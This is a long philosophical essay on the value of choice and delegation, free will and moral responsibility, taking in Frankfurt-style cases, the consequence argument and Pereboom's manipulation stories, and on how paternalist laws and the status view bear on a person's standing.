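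Choosing a delegate expresses something about a person, but often not what they wanted to express. If a man has his assistant pick a present for his wife and it is wonderful, she can infer that he chose a capable assistant, but not whether he remembers what she likes. How much expressive value he loses by delegating depends on which of his qualities he wanted the result to reflect. A man who hires a decorator may lose very little, especially if he gives instructions and rejects some of the designs.

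It also matters how long the delegation lasts and whether the person can take it back. Wall distinguishes an autonomous life, in which someone goes on making her own decisions, from an autonomously chosen life, which she chose freely but which may leave her few decisions afterwards. His example is Mill's discussion of the Mormon women of Mill's time. Mill believed they entered polygamous marriages freely, and he also described those marriages as chains. Wall counts such lives as autonomously chosen but not autonomous, because one free decision can take away much of a person's later control. Raz's phrase about successive decisions suggests the same view. Neither has to condemn delegation, since Wall insists that autonomous people must be able to make binding commitments. On their view, delegation becomes a problem when it leaves a person too few decisions of her own.

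A nun who takes a vow of obedience seems to express more of herself in that one decision than most people do in a lifetime of small ones. But she is not the author of everything that follows, because her superiors decide where she lives and what work she does. A defender of delegation might cite her vow against the claim that choices express people, but it is a weaker objection to Raz's claim that people should go on shaping their lives.

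### How much the value varies

Most people would feel a greater loss if someone else picked their career than their curtains, but they disagree about some cases. This disagreement matters for laws that restrict people's choices for their own good. Scanlon thinks that such a law is likely to seem justified when the choice could lead to a very serious loss, people tend to choose badly in those circumstances, the choice has minimal demonstrative value, and the tendency to choose badly is so widespread that the law does not single out any group as inferior. Cases are harder to settle when some people do not regard the forbidden choice as a mistake. A helmet law takes more from a motorcyclist who sees riding without a helmet as part of the life he has chosen than from one who merely finds helmets uncomfortable.

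The value of an option also depends on a person's past. Wall describes a man who builds his life around his family farm until market pressure puts such farms out of business. Other jobs may be open to him, as they are to everyone else, but he has lost the life he chose. Wall calls the options someone needs to continue such a life *vital options*. Raz similarly observed that the longer and more deeply people have been committed to a project, the less able they are to replace it. So a school-leaver with no attachment to farming could lose the same option and hardly be affected.

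The accounts differ most about people who do not care whether they choose. For Scanlon, the demonstrative value of a choice depends on what the person cares about, so someone with no interest in furniture loses almost none of that value when a decorator chooses for her. Wall assumes that autonomy makes a person's life better whatever her attitude to it. He can agree about the furniture, because he is concerned with the pattern of a whole life, but he would say that a woman who happily lets her parents decide where she works, whom she marries and where she lives has missed something good. For Raz, the answer depends partly on her society. He says that people in a culture that supports autonomy can prosper only by being autonomous, but he does not think that everyone everywhere has needed autonomy to live well. On his view, the woman might lose a great deal in a modern city but little in a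 village where nearly everyone inherits a trade.

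## Whether acting freely requires being able to do otherwise

In *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke describes a man who is carried into a room while fast asleep and locked in. When he wakes, he finds someone there he has been longing to talk to, and he gladly stays. Locke does not say whether the man tries the door, so we can suppose he doesn't know it is locked.

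Locke thought nobody would doubt that the man stays voluntarily, because he prefers staying to leaving. But Locke denied that the man is at liberty. For Locke, a person is at liberty with respect to an action when she has the power to do it or not do it, whichever she prefers, and this man would have remained in the room whatever he preferred. Similarly, Locke thought that a paralysed man who would rather sit still than move sits still voluntarily, even though he could not get up.

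The man in the room resembles the person Wall imagined, who has hardly any significant options but happens to live as she would have chosen. Philosophers of free will have long asked whether what someone does can be her own when she could not have done anything else. Most recent philosophers approach this question by asking when people are morally responsible for what they do, meaning that it is appropriate to praise, thank, blame or resent them for it. If the man had promised to meet his sister that evening, then according to *leeway* theories she could appropriately blame him for staying only if he was able to do otherwise. According to *sourcehood* theories, his responsibility depends on whether he was the origin of what he did, which he may have been even if he had no alternative.

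### The principle of alternative possibilities

Leeway theorists defend the *principle of alternative possibilities*, which says that someone is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) gives the example of Kurt, who steals John's lunch. We would normally blame Kurt, but blaming him no longer seems right if a bully forced him to do it or someone had brainwashed him. An obvious explanation is that in those cases he could not have refrained.

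A short argument also supports the principle, at least as it applies to blame. Suppose Kristin robs a bank. If she is blameworthy, she ought not to have robbed it. But if she ought not to have robbed it, she must have been able to refrain, because nobody is obliged to do what is impossible for them. So if Kristin is blameworthy, she could have refrained. This argument does not extend to praise, because a person who deserves praise has done what she ought to do, and it does not follow that she could have done anything else.

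The principle that acting freely requires being able to do otherwise needs a qualification. When Martin Luther refused to recant before the emperor Charles V, he reportedly said that he could do no other. We praise him even if his conscience left him no alternative. Similarly, we blame a drunk man for punching someone even if he could not stop himself. Defenders of the principle therefore say that a person need only have had alternatives at some earlier time. Luther's past choices helped to form his conscience, and the drunk man could have decided not to drink.

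Much of the interest in the principle comes from *determinism*, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards. If determinism implies that nobody could ever have acted otherwise, and responsibility requires that they could, then in a deterministic world nobody is responsible for anything. *Incompatibilists* think determinism rules out free will, and *compatibilists* disagree. A handout for MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* divides incompatibilists into hard determinists, who accept determinism and conclude that nobody has free will, and libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics), who reject determinism.

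Locke's example does not refute the principle, because the man both stays in the room and decides to stay. He could not have avoided staying, but it is far from clear that his sister can blame him for that, since the door was locked. She can blame him for deciding to stay, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door. A counterexample would have to describe someone who could not have decided otherwise and is still responsible for the decision.

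### Frankfurt's case of Jones and Black

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1969) offered such a case in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, beginning with threats. Jones decides to do something for reasons of his own. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it, and he does. If Jones panics and forgets his decision, the threat explains his action and excuses him. But suppose the threat would have been enough to make him act, yet he acted only because of his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks we should then judge him just as we would if nobody had threatened him.

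An objector could say that this Jones had an alternative after all, since he could have defied the threat and taken the penalty. People do disagree about such cases. If a mugger says "your money or your life", we might say that the victim could have refused, because he had control of his arm and knew what refusing involved, or that he couldn't, because no reasonable person would have. Frankfurt avoided the dispute by changing the story:

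1. Jones is about to make up his mind. Another man, Black, wants him to do a particular thing but prefers not to interfere unless he has to.
2. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. For instance, Jones's face might always twitch when he is about to choose one course and never when he is about to choose the other.
3. If Black saw that Jones was going to decide against his wishes, he would make Jones decide and act as he wanted, perhaps by hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of his brain.
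4. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do exactly what Black wants, and does it. Black never intervenes.

Jones could not have decided or acted otherwise, because Black was ready to prevent it. Yet Jones seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had been absent. In a version by John Martin Fischer that philosophers often discuss, Black is a surgeon who has secretly put a device in Jones's brain. If the device detects that Jones is inclined to vote for the Democrat, it will make him decide to vote for the Republican. Jones votes Republican on his own, and the device only monitors him.

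According to Frankfurt, the principle looks plausible because we usually think of cases such as the bully's threat, in which the same circumstances make an action unavoidable and bring it about. In Jones's case, Black makes the action unavoidable but does not bring it about. Without Black, Jones would make the same decision for the same reasons. Black's presence therefore does not help to explain what Jones did, and Frankfurt sees no reason to count it in Jones's favour. When people excuse themselves by saying they had no choice, we assume that this was why they acted. Frankfurt therefore proposed a different principle, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it *only* because he could not have done otherwise. Under this principle, someone who could not have avoided an action may still be responsible for it if he also really wanted to do it.

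Frankfurt pointed out that a machine or natural forces could take Black's place, which may make the story seem less remote from ordinary responsibility. In a later, more realistic example, he described a man who takes a drug because he expects to enjoy it, without knowing that he is addicted. If the man had not decided to take it, his addiction would have driven him to. He still seems responsible for taking the drug.

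### Whether Jones still had an alternative

Some defenders of leeway reply that Jones did have an alternative. He could have been inclined to vote for the Democrat, which the device was designed to detect. Or, in the version Margery Naylor defended, he could have avoided *voting for the Republican on his own*, because if he had leaned the other way, the device would have produced the vote. Fischer called these small alternatives "flickers of freedom". Philosophical Disquisitions (2011), a philosophy blog, explains why incompatibilists like this reply. Jones would not have even a flicker in a deterministic world, so if flickers are what make him responsible, Frankfurt's cases do not help to show that people could be responsible in such a world.

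Fischer accepts that flickers exist but denies that they are robust enough to matter. If the device had intervened, something would have happened to Jones without his deciding anything. It is hard to see how that possibility could help make him responsible for the vote he actually cast.

Naylor's supporters can answer that the intervention would have happened only because Jones was leaning towards the Democrat, whereas a stroke might strike him whatever he was thinking. By leaning that way, he would have avoided the decision we now blame him for. This is a fair point, but Jones knew nothing about the device. He could not have thought of setting it off to avoid blame, so it is odd to hold it against him that he didn't.

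In *The Robustness Requirement on Alternative Possibilities*, Taylor Cyr argues that defenders of flickers can neither weaken nor abandon the demand for robust alternatives. He also thinks that seeing why helps clarify that leeway and sourcehood theorists disagree about the grounds of our freedom. This seems right. Perhaps every story like Frankfurt's leaves the agent some tiny alternative, but leeway theorists also need that alternative to be part of what makes him responsible. If a better device removed the flicker but left Jones's thoughts exactly as they were, it is hard to see why we should start to excuse him.

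### The dilemma about the sign

Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet each developed a more serious objection about the sign that Black relies on. Either the twitch guarantees what Jones will decide, or it doesn't.

If the twitch guarantees Jones's decision, then something before the decision settled it, and libertarians will not agree that he is responsible. Most defenders of the principle are libertarians, so Frankfurt cannot simply assume that Jones is responsible. If the twitch is only a good indication of what Jones will decide, he could still have decided the other way after Black saw it and chose to leave him alone. That alternative is a normal decision, much more than a flicker of freedom. So in both versions, Jones either has alternatives or is not clearly responsible.

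Fischer responds by accepting that the sign guarantees the decision, without assuming that Jones is responsible. He thinks we can still ask whether the lack of alternatives is what excuses Jones. Black and his device help to ensure that Jones has no alternative, but they have no effect on what he does, so they can't be what excuses him. Fischer concludes that if determinism does excuse people, it isn't because they lack alternatives. Leeway theorists can object that a conclusion about one way of losing alternatives may not apply to another. Determinism would take away Jones's alternatives by producing his decision, whereas Black takes them away by being ready to intervene.

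Other philosophers have tried to repair the story by removing the sign. In a case by Alfred Mele and David Robb, Black starts a process in Jones's brain that will make him vote Republican at a particular moment unless he decides to do so on his own at that very moment. The process doesn't need to predict anything. It runs alongside Jones's own thinking without affecting it, and it has already disabled the parts of his brain that could have produced any other decision. When the moment comes, Jones decides on his own to vote Republican.

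David Hunt's version is simpler. Nothing determines how Jones's deliberation will go, but something has blocked every neural pathway that would have led him to decide to vote for the Democrat. Jones never runs into the blocks, like a man who walks down a corridor without trying the side doors, all of which are locked.

Critics reply that blocking every alternative amounts to determining the decision, because the state of Jones's brain, including the blocks, then guarantees the result. Hunt can say that the blocks guarantee the decision without producing it, just as the locked doors do not push the man down the corridor. But anyone who thinks a guarantee is enough to remove responsibility will not accept this, and the example gives them no independent reason to change their minds.

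Derk Pereboom's *tax evasion* case avoids this problem more successfully. Joe is considering whether to claim a tax deduction that he knows is illegal. He is inclined to claim it, and only a strong moral reason could change his mind. Whether one will occur to him is not settled in advance, and if one does, he may still decide to cheat. A neuroscientist has implanted a device that will make Joe cheat if it detects a strong enough moral reason. None occurs to him, and he cheats while the device does nothing.

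In this story, the sign never occurs, so it cannot have caused Joe's decision. Its absence does not guarantee the decision either, because a moral reason could occur to him at any moment until he decides. Yet he could not have decided to pay the full tax, because he would first have needed a strong moral reason, which would have triggered the device.

A leeway theorist can say that Joe had an alternative that matters, because he could have thought harder about whether cheating was wrong. If he had, the device would have taken over, and he would not have been to blame for the result. But Joe didn't know this. As far as he could tell, thinking about morality was at most a step towards deciding to pay. Thinking harder is a better alternative than Jones's flicker, since Joe ought to have done it. Even so, we seem to blame him for deciding to cheat, and not merely for failing to reflect first.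 The case does not settle the matter, but of the three it is the hardest for leeway theorists to dismiss.

### The consequence argument

The other major argument on the leeway side is Peter van Inwagen's *consequence argument*. He argues that if determinism is true, nobody can ever do otherwise, because our actions are consequences of the laws of nature and events long before our birth, and we have no control over either.

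To state it more exactly, let P be a complete description of the world at some time before there were any people, L the laws of nature, and A the statement that Kurt steals John's lunch. Write N(x) to mean that x is true and nobody has ever had any choice about whether it is. Van Inwagen uses two rules. If x could not possibly have been false, like a truth of arithmetic, then N(x). And if N(x) and N(if x, then y), then N(y). The argument goes:

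1. If determinism is true, then necessarily, if P and L are both true, so is A.
2. This is the same as saying that, necessarily, if P is true, then if L is true, A is true.
3. So N(if P, then if L, then A), by the first rule.
4. N(P), because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. So N(if L, then A), by the second rule.
6. N(L), because nobody has a choice about the laws of nature.
7. So N(A), by the second rule again. Nobody, including Kurt, had any choice about whether he stole the lunch.

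Compatibilists who want to keep the ability to do otherwise have to reject one of these steps. David Lewis argued that "having a choice about the laws" is ambiguous. Kurt could not have done anything that would itself have broken a law of nature, such as making the lunch travel faster than light. But he may still have been able to leave the lunch alone, and it may be that if he had, the laws or the past would have been very slightly different from the start of the episode. Lewis found only the first ability incredible. Incompatibilists find it hard to believe that Kurt was able to leave the lunch alone if doing so required a different past or different laws.

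Frankfurt's followers can accept van Inwagen's conclusion and deny that it matters, because they do not think that responsibility requires alternatives. But responsibility could still be incompatible with determinism. Fischer argued in *Responsibility and Control* (1982) that an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt that alternatives are unnecessary. Black does not interfere with Jones's decision, while in a deterministic world the distant past does produce it. So a compatibilist who gives up alternatives still needs to explain why a decision produced this way can be a person's own.

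Van Inwagen thought that denying moral responsibility would be absurd, so he rejected determinism. Scanlon finds this an odd reason for accepting or rejecting a general claim about how the physical world works. He also doubts that it would help if determinism were false. If our decisions resulted from physical processes that involved some chance, they would still result from our constitution and from what had happened to us, and the apparent threat to responsibility would remain.

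### Reading "could have done otherwise" more modestly

Some compatibilists reject both Frankfurt's conclusion and van Inwagen's. Kadri Vihvelin (2000), in *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities*, holds that Frankfurt's stories should not change the mind of anyone who starts with the common-sense view that responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise. She thinks that people persuaded by the stories have fallen for a bad argument.

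Vihvelin, Michael Smith and Michael Fara have each defended a reading of "could have done otherwise" on which Jones could have voted for the Democrat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the idea with the example of Tim, who is stranded in the wilderness, miles from any car. Tim can drive in the sense that he still has the skill, which is a *general ability*, but he lacks the ability to drive given everything about his situation.

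General abilities resemble dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, although it won't break if dropped. Similarly, Jones still has the ability to weigh the candidates and vote for either. The device would interfere if he tried to use this ability, but it has not taken the ability away. Determinism doesn't take away general abilities either. A silent person can still speak English, even if earlier events guaranteed that she would be silent just then.

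This reading explains much about whom we excuse, because small children, people with severe compulsions and hypnotised people often lack some general ability to control themselves. But it seems to change the subject. People who say that Kurt could not have done otherwise usually mean that he could not have done otherwise then and there. Locke's prisoner has the general ability to walk out of rooms, but he still can't leave the locked one. If leeway consists only of general abilities, a person can have plenty of it while having only one option.

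Philosophers are still looking for a reading of "able to do otherwise" that lies between a bare skill and an ability to change the past. One proposal is that determinism holds at the level of physics but leaves real alternatives at the level at which we describe people and their intentions, because the same state of mind can go with many different physical states. In *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024) define a condition for having alternatives in terms of what is accessible to an agent, either at the time of the action or earlier. Including the earlier time is sensible because, although Locke's man had no way out after the door was locked, someone who walked in knowing about the lock would have had an alternative a minute before.

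### Being the source of one's actions

Sourcehood theorists hold that what makes an action a person's own is how she actually came to do it. Frankfurt's 1971 account appeals to *higher-order desires*, which are desires about one's desires. He compares two drug addicts, neither of whom can resist the drug. Both want it, but the unwilling addict wishes this desire would not move him to act, while the willing addict wants it to. Both will take the drug, but only the willing addict identifies with his motive, and Frankfurt holds him responsible for taking it.

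This account explains why we admire Luther, who fully endorsed the conscience that compelled him. But a person can have higher-order desires for bad reasons. A hypnotist who can give someone a craving can presumably also give them a desire to have it, and it would be strange if this second desire made them more responsible.

Fischer and Mark Ravizza instead distinguish two kinds of control. In their example, Sally is taking a driving lesson in a car with dual controls. She steers the car to the right, and the instructor lets her. If she had shown any sign of going another way, he would have steered it to the right himself. Sally lacks *regulative control* over where the car goes, because it would have gone right in any case. But she has *guidance control*, because her steering takes it there. Fischer and Ravizza think guidance control is the kind that responsibility for actions requires.

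To have guidance control, a person must act from a process that responds to reasons. We can test this by imagining that Jones deliberates in the same way, without the device, but has much better reasons to vote for the Democrat. If, in at least one such case, he would recognise those reasons and vote accordingly, his deliberation responds to reasons. A man with an overwhelming compulsion would do the same thing however good the reasons against it were. We use these imaginary cases to learn how Jones's mind works, just as we find out whether a thermostat works by asking what it would do in colder weather. Jones need not have been able to bring them about, so the test does not rely on the principle of alternative possibilities. Guidance control is also compatible with determinism, because a process can respond to reasons even if something caused it.

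*Source incompatibilists* agree that whether an action is free depends on its actual history, but they think a deterministic history rules out freedom. If the distant past and the laws of nature guarantee everything we do, they argue, then the past is the ultimate source of our actions. Pereboom's best-known argument for this view, developed in *Living without Free Will* (2001), compares four stories in which a man called Plum murders White for selfish reasons. In each, he satisfies the usual compatibilist conditions: he endorses the desire he acts on, and his reasoning would have responded to some reasons not to kill.

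- In the first story, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain directly so that he reasons selfishly.
- In the second, neuroscientists programmed him at the beginning of his life so that he would often reason selfishly, and this now leads him to kill White.
- In the third, his family and community trained him to reason this way when he was too young to resist.
- In the fourth, Plum is an ordinary person in a deterministic world, who grew up in ordinary circumstances.

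Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in the first story. He then argues that no difference between one story and the next is important enough to make Plum responsible in only one of them, so Plum isn't responsible in the fourth story either. He says the best explanation of our judgment in all the stories is that factors beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

Compatibilists can reply that the stories differ in a way that matters. Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind an action be the agent's own, and they could deny that Plum's is his own when neuroscientists are controlling his brain. This is plausible for the first story but less so for the second, in which Plum has had a whole life to reflect on his character. The philosopher Michael McKenna prefers to reverse the argument. It is not obvious that an ordinary person in a deterministic world lacks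 responsibility. If the stories do not differ in any way that matters, then it is not obvious that Plum lacks it in the first story either, provided we remember how much of his normal reasoning he has kept.

We may also be reacting less to determinism in the first story than to the neuroscientists, who are using Plum for their own ends. Pereboom answers that he would make the same judgment if a machine that nobody had designed did the manipulating. People who share that judgment have a reason to accept his conclusion, although they may then have to give up much of their ordinary practice of blaming people. Raz's account of how someone becomes part author of his life requires, among other things, independence from other people's manipulation. He could therefore say that Plum's life lacks something in the first two stories that it has in the fourth, whatever we decide about blame.

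Scanlon's compatibilism also allows him to resist Pereboom. He thinks we can criticise someone for behaving callously without first showing that he is responsible for *becoming* callous. He also thinks an implanted attitude, such as the hypnotist's suggestion, is not a person's own because it is cut off from his other beliefs and desires. This explains why hypnosis excuses people, but the same reasoning does not obviously excuse Plum in the second story, whose selfishness fits with everything else about him.

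### What follows for the value of options

If sourcehood is enough for responsibility, people do not need alternatives for their actions to be their own. Locke's man may be fully responsible for spending the evening in the room, so we can't object to the lock on the grounds that it takes away his responsibility. We would have to object for other reasons. He may want to go home later, and the lock would stop him. Locking him in may be an insult, even if he never finds out. Or it may be bad for him simply to lack the opportunity to leave.

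If responsibility requires being able to do otherwise, removing a person's options can remove her authorship of what she does. But only an extreme restriction would do this, because the principle of alternative possibilities requires just one alternative. The principle therefore gives no reason to prefer a long menu to a short one. McKenna has proposed a stronger version, though he thinks Frankfurt-style cases can refute it. The alternative must be within the person's control, morally less bad, and something she could reasonably have considered. It doesn't count that she could have sat down and whistled a tune. Two options would satisfy even this version, provided that one of them was decent and she had reason to think of it.

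Leeway theorists also allow people to be responsible because of alternatives they had in the past. The nun who freely took a vow of obedience may therefore be responsible for what she does under it, even when she can no longer bring herself to disobey. Raz requires more, because being the author of one's life takes successive decisions and an adequate range of options throughout. A defender of Raz should therefore not rely on the principle of alternative possibilities to explain why people need many options, because authorship of a life can require alternatives even if responsibility for an action does not.

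Having options may matter more for omissions than for actions. In one example, Bob sees a robbery outside his house and decides not to bother calling the police, unaware that every telephone in the city is out of order. We can blame him for not trying, but it seems wrong to blame him for failing to call, because he couldn't have. Fischer and Ravizza once concluded that people need alternatives to be responsible for an omission but not for an action. They later withdrew this claim because some omissions resemble Frankfurt's cases. For example, a lazy lifeguard may decide not to save a swimmer, not realising that if he had even considered it, a sudden terror would have paralysed him.

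Ordinary cases are more like Bob's than the lifeguard's. A student who had no means of cheating doesn't deserve credit for not cheating on that occasion, and a cashier whose employer has made theft impossible doesn't deserve credit for not stealing. Being able to earn such credit is a reason to value some options that a person will never take, and sourcehood theorists can accept this reason.

Determinism makes less difference to the value of options than the debate about free will might suggest. Even if the diner's childhood and the laws of nature guarantee that she will say "stew", her meal still depends on what she says, so a companion who orders for her takes away a real choice in a deterministic world as much as in any other. Scanlon argues that choice would keep its predictive and demonstrative value even if our decisions had causes, but he admits that he finds this difficult to prove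 and that his attachment to a theory may be misleading him.

Scanlon applies the same reasoning to social institutions. Suppose a fairly equal society needs some people to work overtime and offers volunteers a bonus. Whether someone volunteers will depend partly on her upbringing, which she did not choose. Scanlon thinks this does not make the result unfair, because the society has let the outcome depend on her decision and given her good conditions in which to make it. If she were so poor that she could hardly refuse, he would object to those conditions, not to the fact that her decision had causes.

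Scanlon therefore separates two questions that the debate over Frankfurt's cases tends to conflate. Blame depends on the attitudes a person's action expressed, and the alternatives he had are often irrelevant to this. The value of choice depends on whether the situation was set up so that the outcome would follow his response. The willing addict takes the drug, wants to take it and wants to be moved by that desire, so Scanlon counts him as free for the purposes of blame. But he is unfree from the standpoint of the value of choice, because he has not had a fair chance to make the outcome match his preferences, whatever they might have been.

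The husband buying a bracelet for his wife could be in the same position. Suppose he chooses it himself after much thought, and his assistant has secretly arranged for the shop to deliver that bracelet whatever he picks. His wife is right to see his taste and memory in the gift, because they led him to choose it. But if he had remembered at the last moment that she never wears gold and changed his mind, she would still have received the bracelet. Though he lost nothing by the arrangement that evening, Scanlon would still say that he had reason to want a different one.

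## How having a choice recognises a person's standing

A teenager whose mother insists on choosing his clothes may end up wearing exactly what he would have picked, and he may have no wish to express himself through clothes. Scanlon thinks he could still reasonably feel humiliated, because people expect boys of his age to dress themselves, and her insistence suggests that he lacks "the status of a competent person".

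### When being passed over carries a judgment

As Scanlon describes it, choice has symbolic value only where people expect one another to decide a matter for themselves unless they are incompetent to do so. Anyone who lacks the choice then appears incompetent, to others or to herself. She can lose this value by leaving to others a decision that her peers make for themselves, but it is worse if others refuse to let her decide.

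The diner who orders for herself to hide her ignorance of the cuisine is avoiding the milder loss. She might gladly take her friend's advice if he texted it before dinner, without the rest of the table knowing, so the value she protects by ordering has little to do with the food.

Walker gives a purer example in *Value of choice* (*Journal of Medical Ethics*). A patient needs one of two very similar antibiotics. She trusts her doctor to know which is better, and she does not think picking one would shape her life. So she has no instrumental reason to choose, and no reason of the kind Mill or Raz would give her. She may still want the doctor to offer her the choice, even if she then answers "whichever you think". If he never asks, she may conclude that he thinks her less competent, or less important, than the patients he does ask. She therefore has a reason to want the choice, though she loses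 nothing by declining to make it.

What a patient can infer from not being asked to choose depends on how the doctor treats everyone else. If nobody on the ward chooses an antibiotic, she can infer nothing about herself. If he asks everyone except the patients over eighty, each of them can infer a good deal, even though the drugs are just as similar and her abilities are the same. Walker therefore does not think that doctors must provide whatever a patient requests. Refusing her a treatment that would not work implies nothing about her competence, unless the doctor gives it to other people in her position.

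The risk of insult is greatest for people whose standing others already doubt, such as migrants, people with some mental illnesses, teenagers, and older people with worsening memory. Walker points out that even help can be demeaning if a hospital insists on helping some patients decide while letting the rest decide unaided. A test of understanding can also be demeaning if only some patients have to pass it. He also describes a man who cannot make up his mind about treatment and asks his adult daughter to decide. The man may not have understood the risks well enough for his delegation to count as autonomous, but nobody has slighted him, because he had the choice and used it as he liked.

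Walker's most disputable conclusion is that if a hospital lets younger patients refuse useful treatment, or go home when that is risky, it should let older patients with declining capacity do the same, even if they ignore the information it gives them. He accepts that it is not normally demeaning to treat someone as unable to do what she really cannot do. Much therefore depends on whom we compare the older patient with. She has a grievance if the hospital tests her understanding but never tests a forty-year-old's. If it tested every patient who refused treatment, it would be harder to say that it had singled her out, though some younger patients who had not read the information they were given would then fail as well.

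### Laws that restrict people for their own good

The same comparison with other people affects how insulting a paternalist law is. Scanlon's four conditions for such a law, discussed earlier with motorcycle helmets, draw on all three of his values. The condition that protects symbolic value requires the tendency to choose badly to be widespread, so that the argument for the law does not treat any particular group as inferior.

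Suppose a government makes every bank customer wait a day before sending a large sum to a new account, because fraudsters have been talking people out of their savings. The losses are severe, people decide badly when a skilled caller hurries them, and the speed of a bank transfer has little expressive value for most people. Fraudsters also deceive people of every age, so all four conditions hold. If only customers over seventy had to wait, the law might still prevent most of the losses while inconveniencing fewer people, but it would mark those customers as less able to manage their own money. A government might decide that the benefit outweighed this insult, but it could avoid the insult by making everybody wait.

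Scanlon thinks that people use "paternalism" as a term of abuse because of cases where people disagree about how serious the loss is or how foolish the choice is. Those who want to do the forbidden thing may value different things from the majority, and they resent a law that treats this difference as incompetence. He thinks this resentment need not extend to laws on wages and working hours, which people sometimes also call paternalistic. Whether it is justified depends on the reasons for the law and on what people had to gain from the freedom they lose.

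He does not go through those reasons, but one is that a worker who wants a ten-hour day may be unable to get it by asking, because her employer can hire someone who will work twelve. Like Schelling's union leader, who does better without the authority to accept a small pay rise, she may do better if she cannot agree to the longer day. A legislator can support the limit for this reason while thinking that every worker understands her own interests perfectly. A worker who wanted the extra hours still loses something, perhaps a lot of money, but the legislator has not questioned her judgment. She would have more to resent if the legislator supported the limit because workers cannot tell when they are tired. In practice a law has many supporters with different reasons, so people can disagree in good faith about whether it insults them.

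### Freedom as something people owe one another

Symbolic value is still something a person wants for herself, since she has reason to want others to regard her as competent. Some philosophers think her freedom matters for a reason that does not depend on any benefit to her. On this *status view*, people have reason not to interfere with one another because each of them is an agent with ends of her own. Darwall's argument about the parents and the broccoli and Kant's idea of freedom as independence from other people's choices are both versions of this view.

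In *Liberalism with Excellence* (2017), Matthew Kramer argues that even the freedom to disembowel oneself has value, although nobody would benefit from using it. Leaving the choice to an adult of sound mind credits her with enough judgment to decide sensibly, which Kramer calls respect for her "deliberative maturity". Taking the freedom away to stop her using it shows a lack of trust in her. He concludes that a state always acts wrongly when it removes such freedoms, including the freedom to take recreational drugs, for people's own protection. He makes exceptions for people who are not of sound mind or who have seriously mistaken the facts of their situation.

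Kramer's position is stricter than Scanlon's. Under Scanlon's conditions, it helps if a law restricts everyone, because it then ranks nobody below her neighbours. On Kramer's reasoning, such a law still shows distrust of the people it restricts. The bank customers show why this may go too far. Many of them would vote for the delay because they know how they behave under pressure, and it is odd to say that they distrust themselves in a way that wrongs them. A customer who voted against it has a better claim to Kramer's complaint.

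Arguments from trust also depend on motive. A council might close a cliff path that some walkers love for its danger. If it wants to stop them falling, Kramer's complaint applies. If it needs the ground for a lighthouse, it has not judged the walkers' competence, yet they have lost the same path. Kramer could fall back on Hurka's argument that a person who cannot take an option cannot reject it either, so the closure leaves the walkers with slightly less scope to act. A defender of the status view can add that other people therefore always need some justification for closing someone's options, which the lighthouse easily provides. This version covers more cases than the argument from trust, but it places a much weaker demand on the council.

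Ralf Bader takes a narrower view and counts only morally permissible actions as freedoms. He argues that if the freedom to torture were a genuine freedom, we could not say that freedom as such gives us a reason not to interfere. On his view, the freedom to walk the path matters because it means nobody wrongfully stops the walker, and the opportunity itself is at best derivatively good. Critics can reply that we also have some reason not to lock up honest people, since doing so treats them all as potential thieves and so fails to trust them. We could still stop anyone who actually intends to steal.

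Bader also explains how the status view affects what we should do. If freedom matters because it is good for people, we have reason to *promote* it, as we do with health, and might restrict one person to give others more. On the status view, freedom matters because of how agents must treat one another, so we have reason to *respect* it by not interfering ourselves. Suppose the man in Locke's locked room is shut in only because damp has swollen the door. Someone who wants to promote freedom has a reason to free the door, whether or not the man wants to leave. The status view gives no such reason, because nobody has interfered with him. But if somebody had locked him in, the status view implies that she wronged him, even if he would gladly have stayed.

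The idea that having a choice recognises a person's standing captures an important part of what people object to when others control them. But it offers little to someone whose options are limited by an illness or a flood that nobody caused. Respect cannot explain why a town should build ramps for wheelchair users unless we add some reason to care about what people are able to do. Caring about respect is compatible with caring about what people are able to do, and it seems sensible to care about both.

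### How the value of choice becomes a claim

Scanlon's theory covers both what people may not take away from others and what they should provide for them. His *contractualism* holds that people must be able to justify their institutions to everyone affected, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject, so people can reject arrangements that needlessly deny them a choice. If a council assigned flatmates to its residents, the residents could reasonably reject the scheme even if it matched them well, since letting them choose would be easy. Their objection rests on the normalized value of choosing whom to live with, so it holds even if a particular resident doesn't mind.

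People can also reasonably object to the conditions under which they must choose. Voorhoeve reports in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* that Scanlon thinks it reasonable to reject a principle that holds fourteen-year-olds to long-term contracts they signed without an adult's guidance, because too many of them choose badly, even though some choose wisely.

But if people can demand good opportunities to choose, someone who had one may have less to complain about when things go badly. Scanlon's (2019) lecture *Health Care and Responsibility* accordingly discusses patients' responsibility for needing care as well as the importance of their informed consent.

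Scanlon's test case is a town that moves its hazardous waste. One man never hears the warnings, while a curious woman hears them and climbs the fence. On what Scanlon calls the *Forfeiture View*, a person who knowingly passes up a way to avoid harm gives up her right to complain of it, though this does not mean she deserves the harm. Scanlon imagines another woman who knows the risk but has an outdoor project that matters greatly to her, and perhaps not many years left to finish it. She decides a day's good weather is worth the danger. She is not foolish, yet she seems just as responsible for the result as the woman who climbed the fence.

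Scanlon rejects the Forfeiture View because we all know that we sometimes knowingly choose the worse option, and it is reasonable to want protection against our own mistakes. He adds the case of a man who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard when the trucks go by. If the town did enough to warn him, he is responsible for his injury, just as the forgetful gym member was for losing his shoes. Scanlon also thinks his theory explains most of the difference between the two original victims. The man who never heard the warnings lacked control over whether he was exposed, which everyone would want. The curious woman had this control, though it turned out to be worth less to her than to most people.

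Voorhoeve makes the problem harder by asking the town to choose between two campaigns. The first gives every resident a standard warning, which will make one person, whom nobody can identify beforehand, curious enough to visit the site. The second uses vivid images that would keep even her at home, but each leaflet costs more, so one resident will never receive the warning and will go out for his usual walk. Either way, one person suffers severe lung damage. Voorhoeve thinks most of us would prefer the standard warning, because the curious woman could at least have avoided the harm.

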